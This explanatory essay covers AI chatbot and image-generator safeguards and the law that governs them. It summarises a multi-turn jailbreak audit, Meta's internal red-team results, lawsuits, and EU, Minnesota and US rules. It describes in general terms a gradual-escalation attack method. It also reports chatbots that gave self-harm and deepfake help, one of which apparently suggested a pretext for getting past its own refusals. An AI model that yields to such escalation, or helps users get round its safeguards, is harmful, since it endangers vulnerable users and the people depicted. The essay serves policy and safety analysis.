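A more systematic test can at least compare products under the same attack. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), produced for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University in Canada, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. It tested the first three through both their public websites and their programming interfaces, but Meta AI only through its website because it had no public programming interface at the time.

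The researchers chose ten harmful goals from six of the categories in a Canadian online-safety bill: intimate deepfakes, bullying of children, child self-harm, hatred, violence and terrorism. They left out CSAM because of its legal status. For deepfakes, they asked only for guidance and tools, not for pictures. They attempted each goal three times in English and three times in French, for 60 attacks on each of the seven systems and 420 in total.

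An open-source language model carried out every attack. It opened with a harmless topic related to the goal and moved towards the harmful request over at most 20 messages, so the audit simulated a determined user with some knowledge of how to overcome refusals. A second open-source model, from a company outside the audited group, graded each answer. Refusals scored zero. The grader rated other answers from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were and from 1 to 5 for how specific they were. The researchers added the two ratings, subtracted 2 and divided by 8, and counted an attack as successful if any answer reached 0.75. They describe this threshold as a rating of at least 4 on both scales, although a 5 and a 3 also reach it. Human editors reviewed transcripts to check that grading errors were rare.

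The attacks succeeded 145 times, or 35% of the time, but the average conceals very large differences. The published percentages imply these counts:

| System | Successful attacks out of 60 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, website | 40 | 67% |
| Gemini, programming interface | 37 | 62% |
| ChatGPT, programming interface | 37 | 62% |
| ChatGPT, website | 23 | 38% |
| Claude, website | 4 | 7% |
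| Meta AI, website | 3 | 5% |
| Claude, programming interface | 1 | 2% |

A company that builds an app on one of these programming interfaces starts with the protection measured there and can add its own filters. The audit did not test any such apps. It tried to measure the protection that AI developers add on their own websites, but the comparison is weaker than the table suggests. ChatGPT's website mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the programming interface, and occasionally a stronger one, so the researchers could not tell whether extra filters or the change of model explained the lower rate. Gemini's website also switched between two models. Only Claude used the same model in both places, and the difference between one success and four is too small to mean much.

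Meta AI's rate was low because its filter stopped 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message, and the website sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. This prevents misuse but may also lock out customers with innocent questions. Steel and colleagues did not measure false refusals for any product. They conclude that the resistant systems prove the gap between companies is a fixable design choice. The results make that plausible, but proof would require showing that those systems remain useful for legitimate requests.

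Averages also hide failures in particular categories. On Claude's website, four of the six attempts to get help with intimate deepfakes succeeded, and no other attempts there did. ChatGPT gave such help in all six attempts on each surface. A developer could truthfully advertise a single-digit failure rate even if its product failed most of the time on the harm at issue in a particular case.

The audit's figures are imprecise and could be too low or too high. The original technique lets an attacker go back and retry an earlier message after a refusal, but the audit's attacking model could not do this, so a real attacker might do better. The researchers also discarded roughly 42% of attempted attacks because the attacking model had used the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test. Long, unsuccessful conversations give it more chances to make such mistakes, so this filtering may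 have removed more failures than successes and inflated the rates. Neither problem could plausibly explain a difference between 2% and 62%.

In 27% of the combinations of system, language and goal, repeating the attack produced both successes and failures. A company or court that tries a request once and sees a refusal therefore learns little about whether the next attempt will succeed. Cost is a poor excuse for testing so little, since the researchers paid about $42 for access to the models, not counting their own computing equipment.

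They also compared the companies' age rules with the sign-up process. None of the four products verified age when someone opened an account. Anthropic, for example, restricts Claude's website to adults but asks new users only to affirm that they are 18 or over. It requires proof if it later detects signs that they are younger. None of the companies' disclosures gave error rates for the systems that guess users' ages.

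### Long conversations and model updates

Developers often test single requests, but a chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation continues. Steel and colleagues cite research suggesting that refusal training mainly affects the first words of an answer and fails when a user keeps pressing over several messages. In one study they cite, multi-message attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model that people had considered nearly immune to single-message attacks.

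The researchers' own audit provides less direct evidence. Scores for the ChatGPT and Gemini programming interfaces rose steeply over the conversation, but the researchers plotted the highest score so far, which can never fall. The requests also became more explicit as the attack progressed. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to test the final request both at the start of a conversation and after a long exchange.

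Chatbots in the study offered a helpline or similar resource in 49 of the 84 conversations about self-harm. The first offer usually came by the second message, and 86% of first offers came by the fourth. Chatbots that had not offered help by then almost never did so later, even as the conversation moved towards dangerous content. In three conversations, the chatbot gave both a helpline and harmful material. A company could therefore truthfully say that its product refers users to crisis services even when the product also gives those users material that its safeguards should have withheld.

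Safeguards can fail early in a conversation as well as in long ones. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested ChatGPT with accounts for simulated 13-year-olds. It received advice on self-injury within two minutes and a full suicide plan within 65. Relationships with chatbots that lasted for months have also led to lawsuits.

A model update can weaken safeguards without any announced change of policy. Google released a new version of its Gemini Flash model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the full set of attacks on the programming interface. The overall success rate of the attacks rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but the results for some categories changed much more. Successful attacks on self-harm safeguards fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those for bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6 and those for terrorism in English rose from 4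 of 9 to 8 of 9.

These samples are small, and the largest changes among several categories will always look bigger than they should. Still, a change from one success to six is hard to attribute to chance alone. Someone who had tested only bullying on the older version would have given Google a good report that was wrong a few weeks later. The change was not visible in the overall rate.

### Meta's internal tests before a New Mexico jury

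Developers can test a product before release and keep the results private. Some of Meta's results became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), he accused Meta of creating a "breeding ground" for people who sexually exploit children and of failing to disclose what it knew. His expert witness, New York University professor Damon McCoy, had access to documents that Meta handed over.

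Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, which reproduces an Axios story, gives the failure rates from a red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. They were 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category that combined sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. McCoy testified that Meta's chatbots violated the company's own content policies almost two-thirds of the time. Red-teamers choose requests that are likely to cause trouble, but jurors could easily have thought the testimony described ordinary conversations.

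Meta responded that it had halted the product's release after these tests. If so, the testing worked as intended, and the failure rates do not describe what children encountered in Meta's apps. But Meta had opened AI Studio, a tool for making personalised chatbots, to the public in July 2024, almost a year before the report. The failure rates are evidence against Meta's public products only if the red team tested a version that the public could use.

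New Mexico brought its claims under consumer protection laws against deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). In a deception case, internal test results matter partly as evidence of what a company knew while it was reassuring the public. Meta's defence was nearly the opposite of xAI's in Amsterdam. Its lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that Meta had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Such a warning may still mislead if the company knows its safeguards fail most of the time in a particular test but tells parents only that some content gets through.

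The jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and it counted thousands of violations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The penalty was $375 million, far below the more than $2 billion Meta could have faced. The case was mainly about social media, so the verdict is not a finding that Meta's chatbots were unsafe. It also does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the red-teaming report. In a second phase, a judge was still to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and should pay for programmes to address the alleged harm to children.

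## What regulators require of safeguards and how they check

New Mexico's deception claim against Meta depended largely on what the company had told the public. Other laws apply whatever a company has said. Some forbid a harmful output altogether. Others require the company to reduce the risk of that output, or to attack its own system and record the results. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts may therefore breach one law and satisfy another.

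Suppose Limner, the invented image tool, blocks nearly every request to undress a real person, but a stranger finds a wording that produces one such picture. If the law forbids the result, that picture is enough for a breach. If the law imposes a duty to reduce risk, an investigator would ask whether Limner's maker had foreseen such requests and taken sensible precautions. If the duty is to test, the investigator would want the maker's records of its own attempts to get past the block. A deception case would depend on whether the maker had told customers that Limner could not produce such pictures.

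### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In spring 2026, Minnesota's lawmakers passed the first American state ban on AI tools that undress people, with one vote against it. The law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it, or doing it for them. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only pictures realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person shown.

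The act has no exception for a company with good safeguards or for images made with the subject's consent. The state does not have to show that the company knew about an image or was careless. The act applies as soon as the tool makes an image, even if the user never shows it to anyone, although the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) calls the law a ban on publishing such images.

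The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. TechSpot reports that xAI calculated a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. A court could set much less than this maximum, but the potential liability grows with every violation, unlike the daily penalty in the Dutch injunction.

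A company whose safeguards rarely fail could argue that it did not "allow" a use that it had tried to block. It could also point to the exemption for services that require "technical skill", which the act defines as a substantial application of individual skill and judgment by a human creator in shaping the output. Limner might qualify if only an expert can get a forbidden picture out of it after days of work. But the exemption seems to have been written for tools like Photoshop, the state's own example, and this argument fails once somebody publishes a jailbreak that anyone can paste.

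### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its main argument is that the law violates the right to free speech in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It also objects to strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for companies that prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition. On appeal it said that Grok Imagine, its image generator, has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*.

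This is a more careful claim than the one xAI's lawyers made in Amsterdam, because protections can be rigorous and still fail sometimes. Under a law that forbids the result, however, rigorous protections may not be a defence. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered the strict-liability objection by saying that xAI plainly knew how to identify illegal uses and had still failed to stop them. It did not promise to spare companies with good safeguards.

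The state took its numbers from xAI's own complaint, which said that xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts so far in 2026 and had sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 reports. xAI presumably cited these figures to show how seriously it enforces its rules. They are good evidence that many people try to misuse Grok and that xAI catches many of them. But a company can suspend or report someone for a request that its filters blocked, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the safeguards fail.

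The state also reads the law broadly. Lawyers in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argue that the ban applies if Grok alters a photograph of a fully clothed person to show them realistically in a small swimsuit. Under that reading, a filter that detects only nudity would not be enough to comply. xAI cites this breadth as a reason to strike the law down, and Minnesota's supreme court may have to decide what "intimate part" means.

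None of the rulings so far decides whether Grok's safeguards work. In *Order*, the federal district judge, Frank (2026), refused emergency relief on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026), published on 9 September, reports that he then refused to suspend the law during the appeal.

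On 2 October the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. It is therefore unclear whether the judges doubted that the law was constitutional, found the penalties alarming or simply wanted to avoid harm while they considered the appeal. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the district court only to bar enforcement against itself, so another company would need to check the order's scope before relying on it.

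xAI had meanwhile changed its product. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state, and that moderation of their image-editing prompts had risen by more than 10%. It is fair to ask what remained to disable if xAI's policy already prohibited nudifying real people and its protections were rigorous. There is an innocent answer, since the law also covers consenting adults and, on the state's reading, some swimwear. The extra moderation could consist of harmful requests that the old filters had missed or harmless edits that Minnesotans can no longer make. To find out, somebody would have to label a sample of the newly blocked requests.

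The change may also hurt xAI in other cases, because a company that can switch off a function in one state will find it harder to argue elsewhere that only its users control what the tool produces.

### The European Union's ban and its test for safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or intimate material of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament added it during negotiations in 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, Abreu Advogados, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

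Cooley notes that the ban covers realistic images, video and audio. Altering existing material does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Limner could therefore brighten an existing nude photograph without breaching the ban.

The ban covers a tool designed to undress people because of the tool's purpose. Whether it covers a general image generator depends on the wording about safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the ban as reaching systems whose forbidden outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible in the absence of reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". This is a law firm's paraphrase, so anyone preparing a case should quote the regulation itself.

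Under that wording, a single bypass is not automatically a breach. Since the Grok scandal, any maker of an image editor should foresee requests to undress people, so foreseeability will rarely be in doubt. To establish that the output is reproducible, an authority would need to show by experiment that repeating the request produces the picture again, preferably through the same interface and with the same kind of account. A result that nobody can reproduce would be weak evidence.

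"Reasonable" and "proportionate" allow for the cost of a safeguard and its effect on legitimate users, so a company could argue that it need not block all photo editing. "Effective" refers to results, so a company whose filter seldom works should fail the test. Limner's maker would probably not be in breach over a bypass that took specialists several weeks, but it probably would be over one that any teenager can copy, at least if it knew about the bypass and had time to respond.

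The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), which summarised the provisional deal in May, mentioned only "reasonable safety measures". If both summaries are accurate, the negotiators added a requirement that the measures must work. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Paul, Weiss advises providers to prioritise filtering training data and using classifiers on inputs and outputs.

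Some of this may change, because the Commission's guidelines on the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

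The EU's general market surveillance regulation, which applies to AI systems, also lets national authorities obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector could presumably sign up for an online image generator as an ordinary customer and try to obtain a forbidden picture, so the company could not prepare a special version for the test.

### Duties to reduce risk and the Grok inquiries

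On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. The Brussels Times reports that it asked whether they had assessed the risks and how they ensured that their measures against the spread of such content were effective. The Commission was using the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose Articles 34 and 35 require the largest online platforms to assess the serious risks their services create for society and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Orrick uses the same three adjectives for the nudification ban, so decisions under the DSA may influence how authorities interpret the ban.

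The Commission opened a DSA investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions on the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images, and whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before introducing those functions. Earlier that month the Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

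That evidence differs greatly from the screenshots in the Amsterdam case. Investigators can use a picture from Grok to decide where to look, but the alleged breach mainly concerns what X knew and decided before the launch. A company might comply even if some forbidden pictures got through, provided it had made a serious assessment and chosen sensible safeguards. If it had assessed nothing, it could be in breach even if few people had misused its product. A filter added after the scandal limits further harm but does not replace an assessment that was due before the launch.

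The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Among other things, it is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes and took appropriate steps to keep such content from British users. Ofcom can require a company to carry out a test and let Ofcom staff watch the results remotely. It can also appoint an outside expert to report on the company. In February, however, Ofcom said the act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where the reporters who tested Grok in January had found weaker safeguards.

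Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February into X's Dublin company. The commission is examining, among other things, whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's pictures, built data protection into the design and assessed the impact beforehand. The GDPR also forbids some results however careful the company was, such as the use of someone's photograph without a lawful basis. Companies are responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so a company with no records starts at a disadvantage.

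In early October, News.at, an Austrian news site, listed the official responses to Grok and mentioned no decision by the Commission, the Irish regulator or the British authorities, though such a short item may have left one out. Even if the inquiries end in fines, they are too slow to protect people in the week a safeguard fails.

### Duties to test

A regulator can also require the company to attack its own system. Article 55 of the AI Act requires this of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document what they did. They must also report serious incidents and reduce the systemic risks they find.

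Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider whose red team finds a jailbreak has done part of what the law requires and must then address the risk. A provider that never tested for such failures is in breach, even if no outsider has yet broken its model. This encourages companies to look for failures, whereas a law that punishes every forbidden result can make them wary of recording the failures they find.

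The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter describes the duty in more detail. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or further training to remove refusals. Their evaluations should establish whether the safeguards work as planned, how people could get around them and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Testers should also try to match the skill and resources of the people who might realistically misuse the model.

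The signatories mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and must justify their decision to the AI Office. This is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but it lets a company set a lenient standard and then meet it. The chapter concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Signatories must also consider other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but even an excellent report on weapons doesn't show that an image generator refuses to undress people. xAI signed only this chapter of the code.

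Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through the programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Before requesting access, it can ask the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Cooley notes that legislators postponed other parts of the act but kept 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Office's enforcement powers begin.

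Such a test covers the model, and its result may not hold for every product built on it, because one product may add filters that another lacks.

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which need not be perfect, and must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Most of these duties will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. An ordinary image generator or chatbot is usually not high-risk, so Article 15 will often be irrelevant to a dispute about jailbreaks.

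American states are also starting to rely on outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 contains audit duties, and California's 2026 laws cover AI auditors. Anyone who receives such an audit should ask whether the auditors attacked the product or only compared the company's conduct with its written procedures. If those procedures promise little, a company can pass the second kind of audit with weak safeguards.

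### Duties to tell the truth

Deception law lets a company sell an imperfect safeguard as long as it describes the safeguard honestly. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Implied claims count too, so "we have added measures" could be deceptive if customers would take it to mean that the measures work and the company knows they don't.

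Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it. The FTC applied this rule in 2024 when it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that nobody could fool its system with a photograph or video of a face. The FTC did not have to prove how often such tricks worked. In the settlement, IntelliVision agreed not to make claims about detecting such tricks without competent and reliable testing. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its system cannot produce a forbidden output could face legal action before anyone gets the system to produce it.

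Similarly, under European consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive allows courts and authorities to require a trader to prove a factual claim, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. An absolute claim that an AI system cannot be misused is therefore very hard to defend, because no number of failed attacks can prove it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage, so it does not cover a false claim about safeguards against generating intimate images.

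Companies are often more candid with investors, whom securities law protects against misleading statements. Minnesota's brief quotes SpaceX's stock market filing, which the state treats as covering xAI's technology. SpaceX warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI, and that some had already used it for improper purposes. This warning is consistent with xAI's claim of rigorous protections, but it would be hard to reconcile with a claim that misuse is impossible. Anyone judging such a claim should compare it with what the company tells its shareholders and insurers.

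In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The inquiry gives the agency a chance to obtain internal test results, which outsiders rarely see, and to compare them with what the companies were saying at the time. It does not itself establish that anyone deceived the public.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Standard | Who must prove what | Power to test |
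|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota H.F. 1606, on hold since 2 October 2026 | No realistic nudified picture of an identifiable person | The state or the person depicted proves that the service made the picture; the company would probably have to prove that the skill exemption applies | No special testing power in the act; the attorney general can demand evidence |
| EU ban on intimate imagery and CSAM | Reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards, for tools not designed to make such material | The authority proves that the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards inadequate; the company needs results to answer | Authorities can obtain and examine the product under a cover identity |
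| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Assessment of systemic risks and reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation | The platform supplies its assessments; the Commission proves that they or the measures were inadequate | The Commission can inspect the company and order access to its algorithms |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessment and proportionate measures against illegal content | The company supplies its assessments; Ofcom proves the breach | Ofcom can order tests, watch them remotely and appoint an expert |
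| GDPR | Lawful processing and data protection by design | The company demonstrates compliance | The regulator can audit the company and obtain access to its data and equipment |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing and mitigation of systemic risks | The provider documents its tests and justifies the remaining risk | The AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts |
| AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack | The provider demonstrates conformity before sale | Authorities can examine the system and, under strict conditions, its source code |
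| US deception law | No misleading claims, and a reasonable basis for factual ones | The FTC proves that the claim misled or lacked support; the company needs evidence from before it made the claim | The FTC can demand documents, testimony and existing test results |

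## Product liability when a safeguard is bypassed

A product liability claim requires an injury, whereas a regulator can act before anyone is hurt and a deception case depends on what the company said. Suppose a stranger pastes a known jailbreak into Limner, turns a woman's holiday photograph into a realistic nude and sends it to her employer. She becomes ill and sues Limner's maker because the stranger has no money. To win a strict product liability claim in an American court, she would have to show that Limner is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused her illness, even though someone else typed the request. The maker would argue that the stranger misused the tool and broke its terms.

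American courts have barely begun to answer these questions for generative AI. Most cases so far consist of the plaintiff's unproven allegations and the company's denial.

### Whether an AI system is a product

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if the injured person cannot prove negligence. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove it. AI companies therefore argue that they provide a service, or that their systems only produce words and pictures.

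The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character A.I., an app in which people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. A court assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

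The judge accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether apps are. She held that Character A.I. is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had alleged that the app was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

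The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that designing an app is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened his argument about age checks in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. His main objection is strong for the human mannerisms, since the way a chatbot talks is hard to separate from what it says, but much weaker for the missing age check, since a check would work the same way whatever the characters said.

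Safeguards against forbidden outputs fall between those examples. Limner's victim would argue that the defect is the lack of a good check on finished pictures, and the maker would reply that she is complaining about a picture. She has the better argument if she can describe the check without relying on the message of any particular image, but another court could disagree.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida also declined to hold, "at this stage", that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman considers this plainly wrong and expected the defendants to raise the issue again, but in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges need not follow it. Garcia did not allege that her son had bypassed a safeguard, so the case does not show how a court would treat a jailbreak.

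The ruling matters for companies that supply a model to other companies' apps. The judge let the claims against Google continue, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of Character A.I. and helped to build it into the app. A component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier helped substantially to integrate it into a product and the integration made the product defective. If Limner's maker sells unfiltered access through its programming interface and helps a customer build an app on it, it may be liable for that app too.

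### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests for defective design, and some states use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The American Law Institute's influential version of the risk-utility test, in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

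The consumer expectations test works well when a user makes a plain request. If somebody types "undress her" and Limner produces the image, a jury needs no expert to decide whether people would expect that of a photo editor. The test is poorly suited to an elaborate jailbreak, because ordinary people have no settled idea of how long a filter should withstand a skilled attacker. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court restricted the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design.

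An absolute claim can remove this difficulty for the plaintiff. If Limner's advertising says that nobody can use it to undress people, she can argue that the company itself created an expectation of zero failures. If a maker instead says "we block most attempts, and some will succeed", the jury has to decide how many successes are too many.

Suppose a court applies the risk-utility test to Limner, which receives 100 million harmless edit requests a year and whose present safeguards let through 2,000 pictures that undress a real person. A stronger filter would stop 95% of those pictures, or 1,900, but would wrongly refuse another 1% of the harmless requests, or one million. It would cost $2 million a year to run. If each wrong refusal costs a customer 50 cents in time and annoyance, the total burden is $2.5 million, or about $1,300 for each forbidden picture prevented. A jury that puts the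 average victim's harm above that figure should find the present design defective. I expect most juries would put it higher, because a single picture can get somebody fired.

| Assumption changed | Forbidden pictures prevented a year | Yearly burden | Cost per picture prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | $2.5 million | about $1,300 |
| Each wrong refusal costs $20 | 1,900 | $22 million | about $11,600 |
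| Only 20 pictures get through at present | 19 | $2.5 million | about $132,000 |

The last row shows why a company with good safeguards may reasonably decline to add more. That judgment depends heavily on numbers that only the company can measure. California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) addresses this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

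The 95% is an average, which can mislead in a case about a bypass. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures come from people who simply ask and 100 from people using sophisticated jailbreaks. A filter that stops 98% of the simple requests and 38% of the jailbreaks still stops 95% overall. But a plaintiff normally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented her injury. These figures are enough for the victim of a simple request but probably not for the victim of a jailbreak, who needs an expert to run the actual jailbreak against the stronger filter.

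### Finding the safer design

A plaintiff can look for an alternative design in the company's own earlier rules. *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026, pleads both tests. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that her former boyfriend, while having delusions, used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. According to the complaint, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the system to refuse harmful content and reject false premises, but OpenAI had dropped both rules by the time it released GPT-4o, the model he used. Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI could simply have kept them.

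They also point out that OpenAI uses firm refusals for copyrighted material. The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, develop this argument in an October 2026 suit. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI's published rules did not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gave less authority to the guidance on medical advice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since discontinued the model.

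The copyright comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could write a stricter rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked, because nobody knows how often a rule fails until someone tests it. Strict rules about medicine can also harm users more than strict rules about copyright. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and some of them need an answer about their pills. A narrower rule, such as refusing to write a schedule for stopping a prescribed drug, would be easier to defend than a ban on all medical advice.

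A plaintiff could also use competitors' products to show that refusal was feasible. When Reuters reporters asked Grok for humiliating pictures in January, rival chatbots refused nearly identical requests. She would have to consider, though, how often those rivals refuse harmless edits. In California, she could also use the company's own later fix, because the state's rule against admitting evidence of later repairs does not apply to strict liability.

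### When misuse breaks the causal chain

Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) anticipated the main defence in a bypass case. A developer could argue that a terrorist group had repurposed its model through elaborate prompts or further training, and that bypassing the safeguards was a superseding cause, an event that breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm.

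Ordinary misuse does not have that effect. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant remains liable even when someone else commits a crime, if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Limner has a filter against undressing people because its maker expects users to try, so the maker can hardly excuse a bad filter by calling an attempt a surprise. Under California's standard jury instruction on misuse, jurors decide whether the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A novel attack that took specialists three months might meet that standard, but using a sentence that has circulated on social media for a week would not.

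An absolute claim makes the defence even harder to make. A company that says it has made an output impossible has plainly considered that people might try to get it. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular technique, but it can no longer say that it did not expect anyone to try.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and encouragement over several months, and that he got past some refusals with a harmless pretext that the chatbot had suggested. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions", words that Doe's lawyers later quoted. In its answer to the suit in November, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed misuse. It said that Adam had broken its terms, which required parental consent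 for users under 18 and prohibited getting around safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

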